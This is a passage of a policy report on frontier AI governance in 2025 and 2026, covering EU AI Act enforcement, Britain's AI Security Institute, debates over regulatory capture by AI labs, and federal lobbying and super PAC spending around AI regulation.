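Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. The BSA (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final version's added flexibility and better protection of trade secrets.

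Developers must comply with the Act even if they don't follow the voluntary code. Those that follow the code can use it to show compliance, while Meta has to show compliance in some other way. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No American state or federal agency has comparable powers over frontier models.

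The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit. On August 24 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also set up a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

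The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the breach was hard to address under the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. Torchio and Goodger had warned in 2025 that regulators would get a full report only when a company released its model, and might learn of new dangers too late. The adequacy assessments that Microsoft opposed would have given the AI Office some information earlier. That might have prompted officials to ask what the developer was testing and how it was containing the model, though it would not have prevented the breach.

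Politics has limited enforcement too. Axel Voss, a German MEP and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package behind that delay with companies' lobbying positions, article by article, and found that it reflected the companies' main messages, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). But the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models, the part of the Act that safety researchers had done most to shape, took effect on time.

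Researchers can also influence how officials interpret the code. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which analyses a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It separates four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking independently that the system works. It draws on other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist.

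### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain brought safety researchers into government before it had decided whether to regulate frontier AI. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build superhuman AI. The taskforce had £100 million and needed people who could test models for dangerous abilities. Few people outside the labs and the small AI safety community could do this, so it recruited from both. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer.

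The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By September 2025 it had about 250 employees, and Torchio and Goodger cited it as an example for the AI Office to follow.

The institute depends on the labs for access to models. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on these terms. But the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. A lab that dislikes the institute's findings can ignore them or give the institute less access next time.

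Even so, the institute has changed what companies do. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in their safeguards, and said they had fixed them. Both the fixes and the disclosures were voluntary, however.

Binding rules have been much harder to get. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. Britain still had no such law in December 2026. According to press reports in 2025, ministers delayed the bill because they did not want to fall out with the Trump administration and because they wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. The dispute over copyright between AI companies and musicians, writers and publishers made the bill much harder to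 pass.

The institute was also poorly placed to push for a law. It belongs to the government's technology department, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Its researchers can tell ministers what a model can do, but ministers decide whether to introduce a bill. The voluntary arrangement may have weakened the case for a law, because ministers could say that the labs were already cooperating and that forcing them might spoil the relationship. It is not publicly known whether the institute's researchers asked for a law in private.

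### The International AI Safety Report

Researchers also advise many governments at once through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and about 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

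That also makes the report's influence hard to detect, and it is difficult to name a decision that any government would have made differently without it. Governments met at the Paris AI summit less than two weeks after the first full edition came out. There, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to apply the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. By autumn 2026 Virkkunen was calling for an international agreement on AI security, but she pointed to that summer's incidents.

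The report's ideas may have reached Europe's code through Bengio, who worked on both, but the code's other drafters already knew much of the same research. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) notes Bengio's double role and criticises the report for treating safety as mostly a technical problem, when harm also depends on the organisations and people who use a system.

### Does a drafting role give researchers more influence?

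Researchers probably have more influence over the text of a rule when they write it themselves than when they rely on labs to take their ideas to legislators. The best example is Europe's outside evaluation requirement, where the chairs could read Microsoft's objections and reject them. In California, legislators had the final say over the audits in SB 53, and they gave way. Europe's tradition of stricter technology regulation may also explain part of the difference.

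The drafters' power was limited, however. Legislators had already decided that developers must manage systemic risk, and the drafters could only explain how. They also needed the companies to sign the code. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters had to give them enough to keep their support. Britain's researchers had no statute to work from, and their advice did not lead to one.

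Even in Europe, the drafters relied on ideas that the labs had tried first, above all the safety framework. Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the code risked merely legitimising existing practice. The outside evaluations go beyond existing practice, because signatories must now allow them unless an exception applies.

The next review of the code is due by 2027. Torchio and Goodger want the revised code to restore whistleblower protection and require interim reports on models before release. After the Hugging Face incident, the drafters will have a stronger argument for requiring these reports than they had in 2025, but they will still need companies to sign the code.

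## Do the labs write their own rules?

Labs write their own rules in the limited sense that, under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, each lab writes the safety framework that the state then holds it to. But people who make this claim usually mean that the industry has captured its regulators, which can mean two nearly opposite things. Some think labs exaggerate the dangers of AI to win strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Others think labs call for regulation in public and then work to keep it weak. There is more evidence of weakening, because several laws became softer from draft to draft after companies objected. Nobody has shown that labs have captured AI policy as a whole, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think this had happened in the United States.

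### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler formalised the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his view that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. A company that could gain millions from a rule has a strong reason to lobby for it, while the customers who would each lose a few dollars may never hear of it. In the classic case, established companies get a regulator to fix prices or impose requirements that keep new competitors out.

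Later researchers extended the theory to cases where industry gets too little regulation, and to legislatures and courts as well as agencies. Some definitions became very broad. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include nearly all successful lobbying. Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a policy counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest because industry influenced policymakers. A law that serves the public interest is therefore not capture, even if a company helped write it.

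Wei and colleagues also noticed that most people who write about AI policy still use "capture" in Stigler's original sense, while academics now use it for weakening rules as well.

Industry can influence officials directly, by lobbying them, offering donations or jobs, controlling what information they see, or sharing their assumptions and social circles. It can also influence them through academics, journalists and auditors they trust. *Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture instead. But waiting is also risky, because a lack of regulation can itself result from capture.

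Capture can affect how officials enforce a rule as well as what the rule says. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race, and said authorities had let some such violations continue for up to ten years because they didn't understand what was happening. A law on frontier models could fail in the same way if the agency enforcing it has too few technical staff.

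An industry can also try to shape the regulator itself. None of the interviewees thought AI companies were doing this in early 2024. Since then, Google has proposed an industry-funded regulator, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun planning a standards body without government oversight. These plans may have good practical reasons, but the old concern about who runs the regulator now applies to AI too.

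### The charge that labs want a moat

The simplest argument that labs want regulation as a "moat", or protection from competitors, is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million would spend 20%. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinion piece attacking a proposal for mandatory outside audits, argues that for a company already on top, "the most valuable thing the government can sell you is a fence." It says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could easily absorb the costs of such audits but a team of seven engineers could not.

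Warnings about catastrophe could help to sell that fence, and the product as well. A company that says its technology might threaten humanity is also saying that the technology is extremely powerful. The columnist Brian Merchant made this argument early on, in a column titled "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be", which he discussed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*

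Strict rules could also hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, fix weaknesses and switch the model off. A developer that has published its model can do little of this, so a duty to control a model after release is much easier for closed labs to meet. During the debate over SB 1047, the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill.

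Critics of this kind also say that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the tech industry, says in *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that OpenAI always qualifies its calls for regulation, asking for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. An AI ethics researcher interviewed by Wei and colleagues similarly said that policymakers who concentrate on systems that write text or make pictures may overlook AI in policing, surveillance and war.

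All of this could be true even if safety researchers are sincere. Economists describe a similar alliance between "bootleggers and Baptists" during Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* quotes a passage that applies the comparison to AI, with safety-minded people as the Baptists and large companies as the bootleggers. According to the same passage, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's rules, which is awkward for this theory.

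The text of the state laws is also hard to explain as an attempt by the largest labs to burden startups, because the burden falls on the large labs instead. Dossier's seven engineers would have too little revenue to meet the thresholds in California and Illinois, and California's legislators raised that state's threshold before passing the bill.

There is better evidence in Washington that the labs' proposals would protect them from competitors. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have covered smaller developers than California's law does, and the three labs' planned standards body might at first leave out some of their rivals. Neither proposal had become a rule by December 2026.

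The evidence is mixed on whether catastrophic risks have crowded out other concerns. Europe's code of practice names four risks that companies must always assess, and discrimination is not among them. But American states have kept passing laws on other AI harms, and both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their child safety laws.

### The charge that labs weaken the rules

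A company that expects regulation can oppose every bill, which is unpopular and may fail, or support a mild one. If the mild bill passes, the company can say that the problem is being dealt with, and legislators may be reluctant to return to the subject so soon. West thinks tech companies deliberately support certain measures to head off bolder ones.

AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none, because it makes the industry look legitimate while business continues as usual. AI Now is most worried about a federal law that requires some basic disclosure but stops states from requiring more. The essay names a disclosure proposal from Amodei as a risk to the states' efforts.

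A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it can avoid spending more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. This subtler strategy would both weaken the rules and protect the company from competition. It fits SB 53 fairly well, since Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and many other labs already did.

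Other interviewees offered less cynical explanations. One thought some companies do put public safety first. Another thought some companies sincerely support regulation, but people with more selfish aims distort their positions, perhaps by accident. The second explanation is especially relevant to labs, where the researcher who proposes a safeguard and the lobbyist who negotiates over it may want different things.

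A lab can also rely on trade associations to weaken rules. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public. According to a congressional staffer, trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and two European interviewees thought that the largest members may have the most control over what an association says. This matters because governments tend to defer to an industry whose members seem to agree.

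Weak rules can even make AI less safe, at least in theory. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a game with a developer that creates a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it for particular uses:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the developer, the specialists or both, with strict penalties.
2. The developer decides how safe and how capable to make the model.
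3. The specialists adapt the model for their own markets.

If only the specialists face a weak standard, the final product can be less safe than with no regulation, probably because the developer can leave safety work to specialists who now have to do it anyway. A suitable standard for both the developer and the specialists can make the product safer and more capable, because it commits each to doing its part. The result depends on the model's assumptions and is not evidence about any actual law. But it is a good reason to be wary when developers ask governments to regulate only the uses of AI, as the large tech companies did in Brussels.

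The best real-world evidence is the history of the bills. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that California's law became weaker after tech industry lobbying. The New York act and Europe's code of practice also became milder before they were final.

But a weak law can be better than none. Illinois built on California's milder law, adopting most of its approach and adding audits. AI Now's argument is strongest where a federal law would stop states from doing this. A disclosure law without that restriction leaves room for stricter ones.

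### Evidence that would tell them apart

The two charges make different predictions about what a lab will ask for:

| Evidence | If the lab wants a moat | If the lab wants weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Low enough to cover smaller rivals | High, with generous exemptions |
| Cost of the duties | High for everyone, but easier for large labs to bear | Low, and close to what the lab already does |
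| Open models | Same duties as closed ones | Exemptions, if the lab publishes its models |
| State laws | Willing to accept strict ones if rivals must comply too | Wants a federal ceiling |
| Private lobbying | At least as strict as its public position | Less strict than its public position |

A lab's private statements are probably the most useful evidence. A public statement may be meant for customers, employees or journalists, but a company that sends bill text to a legislator has to show what it would accept. Mowshowitz applied this reasoning to Anthropic's leaked draft. He assumed that a company does not circulate its ideal law, and concluded that Anthropic would settle for terms he found unacceptable.

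That draft's low size threshold fits the charge that labs use regulation to keep out competitors, while its self-certified evaluators and its limits on state laws fit the charge that labs weaken regulation. David Sacks and the safety advocates, who attacked the draft from opposite sides, could therefore both be right.

Massachusetts is a better test, because Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides there. Anthropic's support for frequent risk reviews counts against the idea that it always wants weak rules, but not against the idea that it wants rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI's preference for Illinois's milder audits looks more like an attempt to weaken the rules. Private letters from both companies to the negotiators would be more informative than their public positions.

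### What experts and news reports suggest

Wei and colleagues asked which kind of capture people close to policymaking feared. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with American, British and European experts. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers gave each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

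| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status and technical prestige | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said labs had not yet made enough money from their products to need a regulatory moat. Another said that when a training run costs a billion dollars, few potential competitors are left for regulation to keep out. The first reason is out of date, because the leading labs have become very large businesses. The second still applies to the most expensive models.

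Some of what safety researchers do counts as agenda-setting. One interviewee thought that voluntary policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful, since self-regulation can be useful. The former congressional staffer was more worried about companies drawing legislators into technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics, when the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Focusing on technical details can also exclude groups that have a stake in the policy but no expertise in machine learning.

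The study has important limits. The researchers chose people they could find and reach, and interviewed nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked about harmful influence on American policy and left out ways industry might improve it. The interviews took place before SB 1047 was introduced or in its first weeks, so they don't cover what the labs did to the bills that followed. The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals that ranged from preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, to economic competitiveness. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say when a policy has departed from the public interest.

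In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for regulatory capture in the news instead. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, revolving doors between government and industry, ignoring existing laws, and "ethics washing", in which a company presents itself as a guardian of safety or ethics but does little about either. The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection that experts had assembled and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final talks on the EU's AI Act.

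They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. Only 11 articles contained none, all of them from Reuters. The companies' most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to national interest and competitiveness were also common. These are arguments for less regulation, so the study fits the charge that companies weaken rules better than the charge that they seek strict rules to burden rivals. But the list of mechanisms has no separate category for the second tactic, so the researchers were less likely to find it.

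The total also depends heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The experts had collected articles about capture, so unsurprisingly every article in their sample contained some. The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any instances they couldn't agree on.

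Birhane and colleagues use the word "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues. They count exaggerating what a product can do and breaking copyright law as mechanisms of capture, whether or not either affects a regulation. Their study covers Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and other large companies as well as the frontier labs. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics change rules, so their list of mechanisms is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

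One item on that list is governments adopting the industry's framing. In August 2024, for instance, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* called their letter "full of industry talking points". If the arguments came from companies, the letter shows how industry can gain political support without signing anything. But the members may have found the arguments convincing, and similar wording would not show that lobbying had changed their minds. Carpenter's warning about mistaking agreement for capture applies too.

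### Safety research as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI*, a 2025 paper by Yew and Judge, argues most directly that safety research itself can weaken regulation. It builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the makers of file-sharing software designed their networks to escape copyright law. Yew and Judge argue that technology can also help companies change future laws. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. If a lab already has safety tests and commitments, lawmakers have less obvious reason to act.

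Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. They describe a circular argument:

1. Labs say the tests are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so voluntary commitments based on them deserve trust.
2. Labs also say the science of testing is too young for detailed laws.
3. Governments and companies therefore pay for more research, which makes the tests look more authoritative and strengthens the case for relying on voluntary commitments.

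Some of the labs' statements fit this pattern. In 2023 OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" and suggested that governments help it mature. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge also point out that Britain's AI institute often keeps its test results private, so the public may be reassured by government testing without knowing what the testers found.

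Officials can also mistake a safety technique for a guarantee. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback from another AI that follows written principles. According to a European Parliament document cited by Yew and Judge, this "ensures" that the model follows the rules, but no training method can guarantee that. The document also described the technique in the language of legal compliance. Yew and Judge add that when AI systems check other AI systems, it can become harder to tell which person or company is responsible for a failure.

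Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument with examples. They don't show that any government chose voluntary standards because of these claims, and they don't say the safety techniques are useless or that companies adopted them in bad faith. A science can also be too young for detailed rules. Anthropic later found that its own tests could neither establish nor rule out that a model was dangerous, which makes it hard to write a legal threshold.

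Later regulation only partly supports these arguments. Newsom asked for evidence-based regulation when he vetoed SB 1047, so a demand for better science did accompany a delay. But three states then made voluntary frameworks compulsory, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the frameworks simply replaced law. Illinois also required audits despite complaints that the methods were immature, though it gave companies until 2028.

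So lawmakers can accept that the science is young and still set a deadline for companies to act. Amodei moved in this direction when he called for a power to block dangerous models. A lab that says "not yet" to regulation can make its position more credible by saying what evidence would change its mind. If it keeps raising that standard as evidence arrives, Yew and Judge's explanation becomes more convincing.

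### Do businesses overwhelm regulators with information?

A regulated industry can also gain control over a decision by submitting more material, and more technical material, than officials can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture." Labs seem well placed to do it, since they have the data, the computing power and many of the leading experts. But it came up in only one of the interviews in Wei and colleagues' study, as something that might have happened when a federal agency asked for comments on its guidance for managing AI risks.

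Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in their collection of comments on federal AI proposals. They started with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, checked its results against hand-marked comments, and compared groups, controlling for comment length.

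| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

This counts against the idea that businesses overwhelm agencies with cited evidence. Businesses also relied mostly on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles than websites. Tran and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy, which some researchers suspect are a way to delay regulation.

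Tran and colleagues also found that businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work, unlike the food industry in public health consultations. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. The researchers concluded that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a small number of organisations in several sectors, not from industry in general.

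The study doesn't show whether frontier labs are among the worst offenders, because it sorts commenters into six broad types, putting OpenAI in the same group as any other company that commented on an AI proposal. Safety advocates have no category of their own either, and most would be counted as civil society, along with privacy groups and many others. The researchers recorded organisations' names, so someone could use the same data to compare labs with safety groups. That would be a much better test of how safety research reaches federal agencies.

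Counting citations also misses some of a lab's most valuable information, such as unpublished tests of its own models. A lab can describe these tests without citing anything, and outsiders may be unable to check them. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, so they may have missed some technical material. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts worried more about companies withholding information than supplying too much. They mentioned OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies' secrecy about their training data.

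The study also does not measure influence. Many of the proposals have not led to a rule, so the researchers could not compare what commenters wanted with what agencies decided. They note that industry has big advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. A company with good access to officials may have little reason to include many citations in a public comment.

### Is the idea of capture misapplied to AI?

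Amodei thinks people misapply the concept of regulatory capture to AI. He points to rules Anthropic has supported at its own expense, and to provisions such as court review that he thinks look self-serving but work well.

This reply is partly right. Stigler's theory best fits an agency that sets prices or decides who may enter a market, and no American agency has that kind of power over frontier models. A lab can also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a court check that led to better decisions would not be capture, even if Anthropic had requested it for its own protection.

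But the modern theory also covers legislation and weak rules, so the absence of a powerful regulator doesn't settle whether the labs write their own rules. Anthropic's record is better evidence against the charge that labs use regulation to build a moat than against the charge that they weaken it. A company can take real commercial risks to support some rules and still soften others, so each clause needs its own assessment.

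Another reply is that accusations of capture can serve an industry. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that complain of capture in order to stop regulation. The complaint appeals to people who already distrust large corporations, who are also the people most likely to support strict rules. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusations that seemed to serve the accuser's interests. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, and Yann LeCun and Clément Delangue, who were then at Meta and Hugging Face, which both benefit from open models.

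Talk of regulatory capture helped make deregulation seem legitimate in Boston's taxi and ride-hailing market, according to a 2021 study by Adler that Wei and colleagues cite. If people believe that taxi companies control the regulator, removing the rules looks like a victory over special interests, even when it mostly helps other companies such as Uber.

Sacks's attacks on Anthropic could work in the same way. His interests as a technology investor are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false, just as a lab's interests don't make the laws it proposes bad.

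*Reverse regulatory capture* recommends being as sceptical of companies that ask for regulation as of those that oppose it. It also suggests checking what people said before they had money at stake, and whether their views changed when their interests did. Amodei does fairly well on the first check, because he worked on AI safety years before he founded Anthropic. Anthropic does less well on the second, because it dropped its broad commitment to pause once it had become one of the leaders. OpenAI's record is also uneven, since it opposed SB 1047 but supported Illinois's audits once similar state laws suited it.

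The test is more useful for judging whether someone sincerely fears AI than whether a particular clause is in the public interest. A person can worry about catastrophe for decades and still prefer the version of a law that suits their employer. To detect that preference, outsiders need to see what labs send to legislators. The most revealing text of 2026, Anthropic's draft bill, became public only because someone leaked it.

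## How do the two sides compare in money and access?

The large technology companies spend far more on federal lobbying than safety groups do. Election spending was more even in 2026, and during the primaries the groups that wanted stronger AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones. But Anthropic gave heavily to the side that wanted stronger rules, so the comparison depends on whether its money counts as industry money. Neither side got much from Congress. Several of the biggest spenders wanted a federal law to override state AI laws, and every attempt to pass one in 2025 and 2026 failed.

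### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. These are the totals for six companies, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | under 3.6 | 3.6 |
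| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Most of the recent figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers April to June, and Tech Oversight (2026) reproduces Issue One's first-quarter count. Raw Story reports the group's 2025 totals for Alphabet and Microsoft, and Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives those for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

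Other counts are lower for the largest companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, reports about $6.5 million for Google in the first half of 2026. The counts probably include different subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms.

Anthropic is still a fairly small lobbyist by any of these measures. It accounted for about a tenth of what the six companies spent in the first half of 2026, and Meta spent nearly four times as much as Anthropic did. But Anthropic was spending at about ten times its 2024 rate, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that it again outspent OpenAI.

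POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more on lobbying in the third quarter than in the second. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company.

The six companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one of the lobbyists, all at private lobbying firms, worked for at least two of the six companies. A legislator may therefore hear from the same lobbyist on behalf of two companies that publicly disagree about AI regulation.

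### What the lobbying figures leave out

A company reports one total for all its federal lobbying. Meta's includes its work on children's online safety, which has little to do with frontier AI. Anthropic's second-quarter total covers export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards. Companies list the subjects and bills they lobbied on but don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, so the disclosures alone don't show that Anthropic and Meta wanted very different laws.

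The figures also leave out advertising, grants to think tanks, election spending and most lobbying of state governments. The omission of state lobbying matters a great deal because the main American laws on frontier models are state laws. A company's payments to a trade association appear, if at all, in the association's own reports.

Safety groups are hard to add to the table because Issue One tracks only companies and some trade associations, and POGO only companies, so neither includes groups such as Encode or the Center for AI Safety. Tax law gives some idea of the scale, since a charity that chooses the tax authority's standard spending test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Meta spends that much on lobbying in about two weeks. The Center for AI Safety and others have set up sister organisations that can lobby without this limit, but donations to those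 organisations aren't tax-deductible.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is roughly true of lobbying, if Anthropic is excluded, but not of elections.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026, each with one group supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

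Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. They gave as individuals, though OpenAI's critics often call their donations OpenAI money. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

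Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million in two payments to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

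Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. The company's money could still help indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and policy campaigns, the group can save its other donations for elections. Nonprofits like this one generally don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't easily check where the election money came from.

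The safety side spent more at first. By late June, its super PACs had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to figures from the publication Transformer cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Leading the Future had raised more but was holding much of it back.

### The race against Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, where the Democratic primary was on June 23, 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that his AI legislation had angered Leading the Future's backers.

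| Who spent | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's network | Elect Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| All safety-minded AI super PACs, including Public First's | Elect Bores | About $19 million |
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | About $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | Elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Bores lost to Lasher, another assemblyman, 35.0% to 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

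About $19 million went towards electing Bores and $18 million, including Bloomberg's gift, towards electing Lasher or stopping Bores. The usual comparison, $19 million against $8 million, omits that gift and makes it look as if the safety side wasted a huge advantage. Because the two totals were so close, we can't infer much from the result about whether money works. Observers also expected Lasher to win, which makes it harder to credit Leading the Future with his victory.

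If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that Bores became nationally known because Leading the Future had made him its main target. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

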